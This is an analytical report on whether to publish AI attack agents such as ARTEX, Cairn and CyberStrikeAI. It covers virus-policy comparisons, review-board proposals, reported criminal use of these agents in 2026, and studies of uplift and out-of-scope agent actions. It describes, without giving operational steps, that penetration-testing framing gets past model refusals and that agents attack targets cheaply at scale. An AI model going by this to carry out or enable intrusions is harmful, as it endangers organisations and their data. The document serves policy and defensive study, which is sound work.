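Viruses and attack agents differ most in how easily other people can reproduce them after publication. A scientist who wants Fouchier's virus has to make it again and may fail, whereas a programmer can download an exact copy of a published agent. The 2026 virus policy relies on the difference between describing an organism and making one. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new pathogens, unless the research involves a foreign country or institution of concern. Its controls apply when somebody proposes to make the result. An attack agent has no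 such later stage, because connecting the published code to a model is enough to make it work, so an exemption for purely computational work would cover every attack agent.

Finally, virus research usually has a funder and a laboratory. The US government paid for Fouchier's work, which gave it some influence over an experiment in Rotterdam. But none of the US policies fully covers private research. The 2026 policy requires universities that receive federal money to report risky projects funded by others, but it only encourages wholly private laboratories to follow similar procedures. Ron Atlas, who helped write an influential report on dual-use research, objected in 2012 that a country can't classify research done abroad and that mandatory controls won't work for a global activity.

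This gap would be much wider for agents. A grant condition could cover a university group, but it probably would not have covered CyberStrikeAI, which came from a security company, and it would not cover a hobbyist working at home.

### A review board for attack agents

Happe and colleagues nevertheless suggest borrowing from the virus rules. They propose review boards that would judge, before publication, how far a new security model might spread dangerous abilities. They say a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, for example, should stay unpublished, and its makers should test it only in isolation. They also want conferences and journals to require a structured statement of each project's dual-use risks.

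They raise a serious objection to their own comparison. Setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which limits abuse, while starting to use an off-the-shelf language model or spreading it further costs almost nothing. They add that if research makes attacks cheaper, even a minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming. Besides looking for new abilities, as a virus reviewer can, a reviewer of agents would also have to worry about an agent that carries out known attacks at, say, a tenth of the price.

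The objection shows that a board could not keep attack agents out of circulation, but it is a weaker argument against using a board to stop reputable institutions from releasing more of them. Most researchers who have released their agents' code presumably worked somewhere that could have asked them to wait. Whether waiting would have helped depends on what attackers could already get elsewhere, and a board would have to judge that case by case.

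The H5N1 dispute suggests that Happe and colleagues' board would act too late. By publication, researchers have spent their money, want credit for their work and may have shown the code to colleagues. Early review has precedents outside virology. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities that studies how to publish AI research, points out that university ethics boards generally judge a study before it begins, though they look mainly at effects on human participants. It also mentions researchers who discover halfway through a project that publication would be dangerous, but whose grant requires them to publish everything. A board that reviewed the project at the start could have changed that condition.

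The Partnership on AI also lists ways such a review could go wrong. Researchers may avoid a slow review, small organisations may not be able to afford one, and a company may use safety as an excuse to keep a valuable product secret. If one group delays its release to prepare defences, a competitor may release something similar first. The Partnership suggests remedies such as a quick route for low-risk work and a pool of outside experts who would sign confidentiality agreements. For agents, the pool would need people who defend networks as well as people who attack them.

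The hardest part would be deciding which projects the board reviews. In the surveys Holtcamp cites, reviewers flagged under 3% of biology projects as dual-use. Almost every attack agent is dual-use by design, so using the same label would send nearly all of them to full review. It would make more sense to copy the 2017 virus framework and ask what the finished agent is likely to be able to do. The board should judge the agent with the strongest model available, even if the author plans to test it with a weaker one, because users can change the model.

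A single approval would not be enough for a self-improving agent. NIH set a useful precedent with its grant for the disputed Wuhan research. It decided that the work didn't need the special review, but told the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. A board could similarly tell researchers to stop work on a self-improving agent if its success rate passed an agreed level, or if it began to attack systems outside the test. The 2026 virus policy also requires a new assessment at least once a year. Somebody would similarly have to reassess an agent when much stronger models came out, though after publication a new assessment could change only what the researchers released next.

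The board should also judge the benefits itself. Virus policy took that decision away from scientists and their immediate funders partly because both have an interest in the work going ahead. Someone who wants to publish or sell an agent has a similar interest. A version of the "No Blue Sky" principle would help. Criminals already use agents against ordinary company networks, so building an agent that does the same at least helps researchers study a real threat. An agent that invents a method of damaging power stations that no attacker is known to be pursuing would need a much stronger justification. In either case, the author should have to say which defenders would use the agent, what it would let them do that they can't do now, and why a less dangerous experiment wouldn't work as well.

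Universities and companies could adopt these two parts of the virus rules, early review and an independent judgment of benefit, without waiting for a law. The government's main means of enforcement, withholding funding, would work poorly for attack agents because so many people can build one without a grant. The outright ban may make sense for a virus that would not exist unless a laboratory made it, but it is the least suitable rule for attack agents. Criminals already have working agents, so a ban on research would apply mostly to the people trying to defend against them.

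## What happened after ARTEX and similar agents were released

Several of the agents that criminals used in 2026 were free to download. The best-documented is ARTEX, which its author published in July and withdrew in October. Other people had copied it by then, and visible installations multiplied in the weeks after the withdrawal. Attackers also used at least four more published agents: Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI.

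### ARTEX before its removal

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. The FBI has traced misuse back to at least August, so by either date attackers began using the tool soon after its release.

The developer described ARTEX as a tool for authorised tests within an agreed scope. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among specialised agents. On servers controlled by attackers, investigators mostly found Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' low cost, adequate abilities and lack of any visible safeguard against requests framed as penetration testing. An attacker can frame a request this way as easily as an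 authorised tester can.

In its notice of November 13, the FBI listed ten sectors that attackers had targeted with ARTEX, including finance, government, defence, energy and healthcare. In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. Sabin (2026) reports in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that the security company CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. CrowdStrike was counting targets, some of which may have kept the attackers out.

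The FBI thinks ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. A human attacker with limited time would probably start with the systems that looked most valuable, but an agent can try them all, so obscurity gives an organisation's minor systems less protection.

Amazon's investigators found that attackers had used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then used the stolen accounts to power the search for more credentials, according to Greig. The price of running a model limits how many targets most attackers can afford, but in this case the victims paid it. Stolen accounts also make the abuse harder for a model's maker to spot, because they belong to real customers.

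Attackers using ARTEX compromised a cloud backup service from ConnectWise, whose software helps other firms manage their computers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants, meaning separate customer accounts. It is safer to treat this figure as the number of tenants the attackers could reach than as the number of organisations they got into, because they may only have tried to enter some of them.

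### Removal and copies

On October 8, Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub and left a statement in its place. Cox (2026) reports in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that the developer denied any connection with the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer added that ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates.

Somebody published an English translation on GitHub the same day. By November 24, the translation had nearly 18,500 stars (user bookmarks) and more than 6,900 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The FBI estimates that the original collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks, roughly a tenth as many. On November 20, users were making a new fork of the translation about every two minutes.

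The FBI also found archived copies, other localised versions and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. The original developer may not be the seller, because The Hacker News lists a build called ARTEX-Pro among the renamed forks.

One definite effect of the developer's decision was that ARTEX lost its original maintainer. That matters less than it would for an exploit framework, because users can still connect an abandoned copy to newer models. Other people can also maintain the forks. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds that operators had made from 11 forks.

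### Counting the consoles

Users control ARTEX through a console, a web page that runs on their own server. If the console is open to the public internet, companies that scan the internet can find it. All known builds, including renamed forks, show the same small icon in the browser. Researchers have used this icon to identify and count ARTEX installations, much as others used an unusual value in Mirai's traffic to count infections.

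Lake (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that the scanning company Censys found 1,465 hosts with exposed consoles in early November. The FBI reported over 1,600, a figure Greig also traces to Censys. The two counts may come from different days. Researchers at Intezer later searched nearly six months of scanning records and found 8,427 consoles.

| What the researchers counted | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
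| Hosts with an exposed console (Censys) | Early November | 1,465 |
| Exposed consoles (the FBI, citing researchers) | Early November | Over 1,600 |
| All consoles seen at any time (Intezer) | June 1 to November 24 | 8,427 |
| Those first seen after the removal (Intezer) | October 8 to November 24 | 7,596 |
| Consoles online in the last week (Intezer) | Week to November 24 | About 4,200 |

The Censys figure counts consoles at roughly one moment, while Intezer's total includes every console that appeared during the period, even briefly. Half of the consoles were reachable for 8 days or less, and 1,458 for at least 30 days. Intezer also counted by internet address, so an operator who moved to a new server was counted twice.

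The Hacker News presents the growth after October 8 as the opposite of what the removal was supposed to achieve. The removal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but it may not have caused the increase either. Intezer found 831 consoles from before the removal. Fewer than ten a week had appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 must date from September and early October, when the average was probably around 150 a week. After the removal, between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week. ARTEX was therefore already growing fast, and news coverage of the attacks probably attracted more users. If the original had stayed on GitHub, ARTEX might have grown just as quickly, or more quickly.

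The English translation can't explain most of the growth. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% ran a Chinese-language build, 19% an English one and about 1% a Korean one. If the rest were similar, about 1,600 consoles used English, which is at most about a fifth of those that appeared after the removal. Most of the new users must have got hold of ARTEX in Chinese after its author had stopped offering it. (The language belongs to the build, and its operator may speak another.)

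Many of these consoles don't belong to attackers. Authorised testers run many of them, Silas Cutler of Censys said in an interview recounted in a Ukrainian news article, *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті* (Сизов, 2026). Security researchers presumably install ARTEX to study it, and others may have tried it for a week and lost interest. A console that disappears after 8 days could belong to any of these people, or to an attacker changing servers.

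TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed installations ran alongside other malicious tools. This is a poor estimate of the share run by attackers, because honest testers use many of the same tools and an attacker may keep everything else on a different server. The counts also miss any console behind a firewall, and the FBI thinks that including these would raise the total significantly. Careful attackers are more likely to hide their consoles than people just experimenting, so the visible ones may be unrepresentative.

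Censys also found over 800 ARTEX installations that anyone could open without a password. Cutler couldn't explain why their owners had left them on the public internet, since ARTEX doesn't need to be there. A stranger who found one could have used it to start attacks at the owner's expense.

### Cairn and the $50 break-in

Open consoles also let researchers watch attacks in progress. In September 2026, Gambit Security reported that it had recovered a criminal's server that held several harnesses, including Cairn. Snorre Fagerland followed this lead for the security company NorForge. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), he describes searching for Cairn consoles that their operators had left open and finding more than 20 that were probably malicious.

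Fourteen of them, with more than 1,100 attack projects in total, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking group. The group mostly wanted lasting access to online shops and their payment systems, which it could later make money from. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whom Fagerland watched break into websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere.

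The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, according to InternetUA's *ШІ самостійно зламав понад 100 сайтів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report. Agents using DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code attacked more than 1,200 sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They typically took about 23 hours to find a weakness and break in. The campaign used about $5,000 worth of model time, or about $50 per successful break-in.

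The agents succeeded at roughly one site in twelve, which the hacker could afford at about $4 per site attempted. A human intruder who had to spend a day on each site at that success rate would probably look for easier work. If the failed attempts also took 23 hours each, a single agent would have needed about three years to get through the list. The hacker finished in weeks, so dozens of attempts must have been running at the same time.

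The $50 figure leaves out some costs, such as servers and the work of choosing targets. One of the group's typical tasks came with a list of shopping sites that a person or program had already sorted by traffic and tested to make sure they accepted orders. The 23-hour figure is also a useful corrective to the FBI's figure of under three hours from target selection to privileged access, which describes only some of the intrusions with ARTEX.

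The reported break-ins varied widely in outcome. The appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a breach of a separate product-support site. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a supplier's website. Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that confidential data had leaked. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took from any of the companies.

Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reports that at least three groups used Cairn for lasting access and financial theft. Sabin reports that Palo Alto Networks linked Cairn to 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Google found it in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector. Fagerland saw no obvious state-backed activity in the open consoles, but he assumes that state-backed hackers know how to secure theirs.

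He also found many apparently legitimate penetration tests. Their consoles could reveal a client's name, weaknesses and passwords to anyone who found the page. The testers had permission to attack, but by leaving the results public they may have put their clients in more danger than before the test. An agent's author could reduce this risk by making the console unreachable from outside by default.

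A rule that applied only to software designed for attacks would miss Cairn, which Fagerland considers a general problem solver. A user gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. Its agents record their discoveries and plans on a shared board, and a person can add hints. None of this is specific to hacking, but a user can turn Cairn into an attack agent by giving it a target.

### CyberStrikeAI's change of owner

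Unlike ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI belonged to a company when it was withdrawn. ThreatBook, a Chinese security firm, had bought the project in late September 2026. In October, the security company TrendAI described attacks on Japanese targets that used CyberStrikeAI (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). In November, Kaspersky reported a campaign against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI in the later stages of the intrusion and took control of whole networks.

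ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version at the end of November. The project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars on a page archived on October 10, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026), so the final totals may have been higher. Some forks remained online, and ThreatBook warned users to question their safety. The warning is sensible because anyone can add malicious code to a fork, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who can read the code or run it on a disposable server.

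There are fewer separate versions in use than there are forks, because making a fork takes one click and many people never use or change theirs afterward. But one working fork is enough to keep an agent available, and ThreatBook could have prevented that only with the cooperation of everyone who had a copy.

CyberStrikeAI's page included an instruction to attack only systems that the user owned or had permission to test. The project also advertised human oversight and a reviewable record of each action. Both features are useful to professional testers, who may need, for example, to show a client exactly what happened, but neither restrains an attacker who has the same software.

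### Government and industry reports

At the end of November, CISA reported "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It named ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Many US departments, including Defense and Treasury, disclosed breaches that autumn, but without CISA's numbers outsiders can't tell which involved an agent.

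There is much less of a public record on PentAGI and HexStrike AI. Google has seen hackers use PentAGI, and the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies named it alongside ARTEX, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI in their November warnings. Intezer found far fewer PentAGI consoles than ARTEX consoles, but its PentAGI count is too low because PentAGI was already online before Intezer's records began in June.

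Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. That fits the growth in ARTEX consoles and has the same limitation, since a reachable agent may not be attacking anybody. Italy's incident-response team reported that, in the campaigns it observed, agents combined weaknesses that seemed minor on their own and wrote malicious code during the attack to get past the victim's protections.

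The FBI made a similar observation on December 5, in a notice that describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to automated attacks. It advises organisations to start with weaknesses on a path to important systems, instead of working down a list ordered by severity. This matters for ordinary disclosure because a vendor may put off fixing a flaw that does little damage alone, and an agent can then use it as one of many steps in an attack. Anthropic's new deadlines for serious and less serious flaws at least differ by only about two weeks.

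Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn, a published agent, to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into several universities in Asia. If Amazon is right, this case may conflict with CISA's finding that agents don't change which vulnerabilities attackers target. But one example doesn't overturn that general conclusion, since most of the other documented intrusions relied on familiar mistakes.

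### Why the copies stay online

The developer of ARTEX and the owner of CyberStrikeAI both said they had intended their software for authorised testing, and there is no public evidence that either was insincere. But attackers had already used agents by July 2026, and anyone releasing a new one could have foreseen that attackers would try it. A statement of purpose can't replace a plan for responding to misuse. By the time Autumn-27 had reason to act, removing the original was almost the only option left.

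Several people still distribute ARTEX on GitHub. Cox asked them why, and what they thought of requests to take it down. He headlined his two articles with quotations, "The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere" and, for the newsletter, "I'm not going to remove the repository". Together, the quotations amount to an argument that removing any one copy is pointless because the others would remain.

Removing a single copy of ARTEX makes little difference, because anyone who finds one page missing can look for another. But that is only true because other people keep their copies up, and each of them can give the same excuse. If they all removed their copies, ARTEX would still exist on private computers and in archives, but a newcomer would have to know where to ask.

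The copies also aren't interchangeable. A translation with 18,500 stars is easy to find and looks trustworthy, while an archived copy may be out of date or contain somebody else's malicious code. The argument was weakest on October 8, when someone published the translation and gave English speakers a version that many of them couldn't have used before. By late November it had thousands of forks, and removing the translation itself would have achieved much less.

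Redistributors could also say that defenders need the code. Researchers have to run an agent to learn how to detect it, and testers can use it to find weaknesses before criminals do. But neither group necessarily needs a public copy, since a security company could get one from a colleague. GitHub's rules may determine whether the copies it hosts stay available, but they don't apply to copies hosted elsewhere.

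### Attacks that might have happened anyway

It is much harder to work out how many of these attacks the published agents caused. Incident-response firms told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, Greig reports. It would be wrong to blame the whole increase on agents, because other things changed during the year as well. But some firms were so busy that they turned victims away, so their records may understate the rise.

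Even an accurate estimate of what agents added would combine the effect of publishing them with the effects of private agents, ordinary coding assistants, and the stronger models that became available during the same year. An author deciding whether to release another harness needs to know what it would add to the tools and models already available.

A large number of victims doesn't prove that an agent was responsible, either. In November, an unknown group put cryptocurrency-stealing malware on about 178 major websites in less than a day by compromising a service that all the sites used. Sabin notes that AI doesn't seem to have been involved. Attackers have long been able to reach many victims at once by finding something the victims share. The Cairn campaign seems new because the agents broke into more than 100 separate companies without needing a shared weakness.

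Attackers could also have switched to other tools. The criminal's server that Gambit Security recovered had Cairn, Hermes and Strix on it, so losing any one of them might not have hindered its owner much. Without ARTEX, some of its users would presumably have chosen Cairn or CyberStrikeAI, so the marginal risk of a single release is smaller than the total damage done with it.

But the same reasoning could excuse every release, including the first. If nobody had published a capable agent, attackers would have had to build or buy one, and some would not have managed it by August. Publishing agents may therefore add a lot of risk overall even if each additional agent adds little, and the first people to publish one have the most reason to hesitate.

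ThreatBook's withdrawal could provide better evidence. Investigators who find CyberStrikeAI in an intrusion can often tell which version the attacker used. Over the next few months, they could record whether its users keep their old copies, move to a fork or switch to another agent, and how long they take. If most switch within days, withholding one agent probably prevents few attacks while others are available. A slower or partial switch would mean a withdrawal gives defenders some time, even with copies still online.

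## How far released agents lower the skill an attacker needs

How much a published agent helps attackers depends on what they could have done without it, and so partly on their skill. An attacker needs different skills to choose a target, find a way in, move through the network to the systems that matter, avoid detection until the work is done, and profit from the result. Agents that anyone can download now do much of the work of finding a way in and some of the work inside the network, but people still choose the targets and collect the money.

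### The parts of an attacker's skill

According to the FBI, ARTEX needs little input once its user has set an objective. The user still has to choose a target, which takes some knowledge of who has valuable data and weak defences. But cheap agents make this knowledge less important. The hacker who used Cairn could tolerate failure at about eleven sites out of twelve, so a mediocre list of targets was good enough.

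Agents perform best when looking for a way into a network, at least if the weakness is already known. Their performance once inside is harder to judge. Cochise did very well there, but Happe and Cito start it on a computer already inside the network, so it never has to get past the outer defences.

Agents don't make a clumsy attacker stealthy. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy and likely to set off alarms, and reports that security software blocked attempts to reach a network's most important servers. ARTEX can succeed despite the noise because it often finishes before anyone responds. It has also listed which machines lacked a particular security product, as a careful human intruder would.

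Making money from an attack still depends mostly on people. An attacker who has stolen a customer database usually has to find a buyer or persuade the victim to pay, and a better harness helps little with either. JadePuffer, the ransomware operation of July 2026, is an exception because a language model carried out all of it.

Running an agent takes some skill, since the attacker has to install it, connect it to a model and notice when it gets stuck. That is much less skill than an intruder used to need, but it still excludes some people.

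### What officials claim

The FBI writes that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The Hacker News quotes Italy's incident-response team as saying that even attackers "with little structure" can now be effective on a scale that used to depend on skilled operators and ample resources.

The public evidence for these claims is mostly about the software. The FBI lists what ARTEX did in real intrusions, including steps that testers used to spend years learning. This shows what the operators didn't have to do by hand, but not whether they could have. If Microsoft is right that Chinese state-backed hackers were behind the ConnectWise attack, some of them certainly could have. The Italian phrase is at least as much about organisation as skill, since an expert working alone also has little structure. The very short instructions in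 the Cairn campaign are ambiguous too, because an expert who trusts an agent might write as briefly as a beginner.

The techniques used in an intrusion are also a poor guide to the intruder. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. An espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as groups rated medium-risk. The campaign stood out because an agent coordinated it.

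Happe and colleagues think that the skill needed to attack "has dropped sharply". However, when they reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they found that attackers mostly used models to speed up what they were already doing and rarely to attempt anything new. Both can be true, because an agent may make it possible for beginners to attack before many of them do.

### Trials with novices

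Researchers can measure the effect of AI on skill, often called uplift, by asking people to attempt the same attacks with or without AI. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* describes an early attempt from June 2023. Four people, three of whom couldn't code, worked through hacking exercises with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped them get working code sooner, but they were bad at spotting its false answers. Four people are too few for firm conclusions, and the model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date.

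The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a much larger trial from the research organisation RAND, which ran it from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading models of the time, and the other half had no AI. Some participants were novices and others had technical experience. They faced three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that made up a complete attack.

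On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5. But most of the differences across the three chains could have been due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices gained most on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but helped them less with later tasks. This early help could still matter outside the laboratory, where many curious beginners presumably give up early. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These figures could be due to chance too, and they exclude everyone who failed.

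The trial may understate how much a chatbot would help a determined criminal. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of them had to follow up three or more times. The Chinese models that most attackers choose for ARTEX would probably have refused less often.

In April 2026, some of the same researchers tried the challenges again with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people with eight hours and a chatbot had almost never solved the harder challenges.

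No novices took part in this second test, despite its title. The researchers ran the agent themselves, and a beginner might not have known what to do about a stuck process. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people would find installing Claude Code daunting. In at least one attempt, a model also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a beginner still needs much knowledge to attack an undefended practice system.

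Evidence from one contest suggests instead that experts gain the most. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers a three-day hacking competition in November 2025, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. The AI teams were 1.4 times as fast overall, and the elite ones 4.1 times as fast. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that less-skilled teams had weaker results. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

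None of this tests a published attack agent in the hands of beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) comes closest, but it covers only one beginner. A student who had never done hacking used CAI, an open-source agent framework, on five contest challenges, and the researchers compared her with 29 people who had tried the same contest. They conclude that CAI helped her get started by giving her an overview and a structure to follow. She was one of the two authors and had about six years' experience running computer systems, so most beginners would probably find the challenges harder.

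### Experienced testers with and without AI

The clearest experiment on people who already know how to attack is *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It matched 40 testers into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model from the Flash family, which is popular with ARTEX's users. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own. Two experts scored each valid finding from 1 to 8 points by severity.

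| Result | 20 testers without AI | 20 testers with AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found flaws inside the internal network | 3 testers | 13 testers | No |
| Went outside the permitted scope | 2 testers, 8 actions | 15 testers, 505 actions | 73 actions |

The agent working alone scored higher than the average tester using AI, but it never got past the internet-facing systems. It kept finding flaws in an application that offered no way further in. One tester's agent started on the same application, but the tester redirected it to a more promising one, and it got past the internet-facing systems.

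Knowing when to persist also mattered. One tester's agent concluded that it had run out of options, but the tester told it to look further, and it eventually got into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. A beginner would have less basis for deciding whether to continue.

AI seems to have helped testers get into the internal network more than it helped them once inside. Those who got in found flaws on about eight machines on average, with or without AI, though only three people without AI got in. Someone without AI also had the best individual score, 158.

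When an agent acts outside its permitted scope, it creates a serious problem for honest testers, who could harm a third party or break the law, but not for criminals. Attackers can therefore benefit fully from a fast agent, while testers have to give up some of that benefit to stay within the rules.

This experiment used one network and one cheap model, and a second run of the agent might have broken into the network. But practitioners have similar doubts about agents working alone. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and only 38% of those who answered the question thought a model could handle the later stages of an attack by itself or with limited checking.

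### The test on 300 servers

In June 2026, Luo, Dai and colleagues in China published *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, which tested 19 models as agents working without human help. They built ten servers around each of 30 known flaws in open-source software. Each server ran one vulnerable service and either one or three services with no known flaws. The agent got the server's address, two scanning tools and Metasploit, but no description of what was running there. It succeeded if it gained enough control to run commands on the server.

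Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, on the servers with fewer services, where the best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, reached about 53%. Each model had three tries at each server and needed only one to succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate per try could therefore be as low as 23%, if it succeeded only once on each server it broke into.

These rates don't measure how much an agent helps a person, which depends on how well the same person would do without it. All 30 flaws were public, and Metasploit already had exploits for many of them, so an experienced tester could probably have broken into a lot of these servers by hand. The agent would mainly save that tester time. Someone who knew nothing about hacking would have had a success rate near zero without the agent, so their gain could approach the agent's full success rate, as long as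 they could set it up and let it run without interfering.

A person can also add what the agent lacks, as the testers in Yu's experiment did. Luo and colleagues attribute 42% of failures to models misusing their tools and 46% to the tools themselves, for example because Metasploit had no exploit for the flaw. A skilled user could correct some of those mistakes or supply the missing exploit. The agent's success rate without a human may therefore be too low an estimate for an expert using it and too high for a beginner who interferes.

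*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) also tests models rather than people, although its title refers to unskilled attackers who run code written by others. It checks whether models from mid-2025 would help with eight simple attacks when the user split each request into harmless-looking steps. A model's willingness to help matters, but a person still has to put the steps together.

The test by Luo and colleagues ended at the first computer, so the agent didn't have to move through a network. It also faced no defenders or decoys. The researchers released their harness and test servers, and said they might restrict or remove parts if these turned out to increase misuse substantially.

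Gemini 3 Pro was able to exploit a flaw that became public only after its training data ended, because Metasploit contained a module for it. An old agent can therefore gain new abilities from updated tools as well as from a newer model, and publishing a single exploit can make every agent that uses Metasploit slightly stronger.

### How much the harness adds

If an attack agent's ability comes almost entirely from the model, publishing its harness helps attackers little. The best way to test this is to run the same model with different harnesses.

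*APT-Agent* (2026) compares three harnesses running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each harness attacked seven network services ten times. APT-Agent succeeded in 84% of its runs, Script Kiddie in 49%, and PentestGPT in 19%. APT-Agent's developers chose the tasks, which favours their system somewhat, but its lead over PentestGPT is too large to dismiss, so the harness mattered a great deal with a model of that strength.

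Newer models still benefit from structure on some tasks. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that agents that followed a professional testing method detected about four times as many flaws in web applications as agents with equivalent tools and no such method. The task did not include breaking into a network. An agent using the method with Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 of 118 known flaws, but nearly half of its reports were wrong. A beginner would have trouble telling the real flaws from the false ones, though an expert could do it.

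Happe and Cito also tried a very simple coding harness, mini-SWE-agent, on their test network. It carried out a first attack but, unlike Cochise, didn't go on to compromise the network in several stages. They treat this as a single observation about one model at one time, and expect agents to need less harness as models improve.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT, but the newer version has both a better model and a better harness, so the comparison can't show which produced the improvement. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that results on the CAIBench benchmark varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on the combination of model and harness.

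The best evidence that special attack harnesses are becoming unnecessary is the RAND test, in which Claude Code solved every challenge. A special harness could not have raised that success rate, though it might have made the attempts cheaper. But the challenges had no active defenders, and a special harness might still help against harder targets or with a weaker model.

### The marginal risk of a harness

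An agent's marginal risk is smaller than its success rate suggests because attackers may already have other tools. If attackers with GPT-4o could already download Script Kiddie, publishing APT-Agent would raise their success rate on those seven services by about 36 points, not 84. If they had only PentestGPT, the gain would be about 66 points. The same release can therefore be nearly twice as harmful in one year as in another, depending on which other tools are available.

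An attacker without a published agent could also ask a coding model to write one. Cochise is very short, and by Happe and Cito's count, the cores of three better-known agents have only about 1,800 to 9,100 lines of code each. Any current coding model can produce that much quickly. Making the agent reliable is harder, because it has to recover from failed commands and keep track of what it has learned over several hours. A programmer can test the code and fix it, but someone who has never attacked a network may not be able to tell whether an attack failed because the code is bad or because the target is well defended.

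Happe and Cito argue that publishing Cochise mainly helps researchers and defenders, because criminals typically use ready-made attack tools instead of building their own. This is a reasonable defence of publishing a small research harness, but it is also a reason not to publish a finished agent with a convenient console, since such criminals are looking for that kind of tool. Litvak's study of older attack tools similarly found that attackers seldom used the ones that were hard to operate.

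General coding agents were already available when ARTEX came out, but many attackers used ARTEX in 2026 anyway, presumably because it saved them work or made it easier to run cheap models against many targets. This suggests that convenience matters, but it doesn't show how many of them would have failed without ARTEX.

A published harness probably adds little for someone who has a top coding agent and can get it to cooperate. It adds more for someone with a cheap open-weight model, and most for a beginner who couldn't build or repair a harness. A direct test would split beginners into three groups, all using the same model. One group would get a published attack agent, another would get an ordinary coding agent, and the third would be asked to have the model write a harness. The differences between the groups would give a much better estimate of marginal risk than any of the success rates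 above.

### New attackers, or more attacks by the same ones

DFRLab distinguishes between AI that improves existing attackers and AI that creates new ones. So far, the evidence is stronger for existing attackers doing more. The FBI reports that small groups can run several campaigns at once, on a scale they couldn't manage before. One group that used ARTEX had more than 200 targets. Yu's experienced testers also produced nearly three times as many findings with AI.

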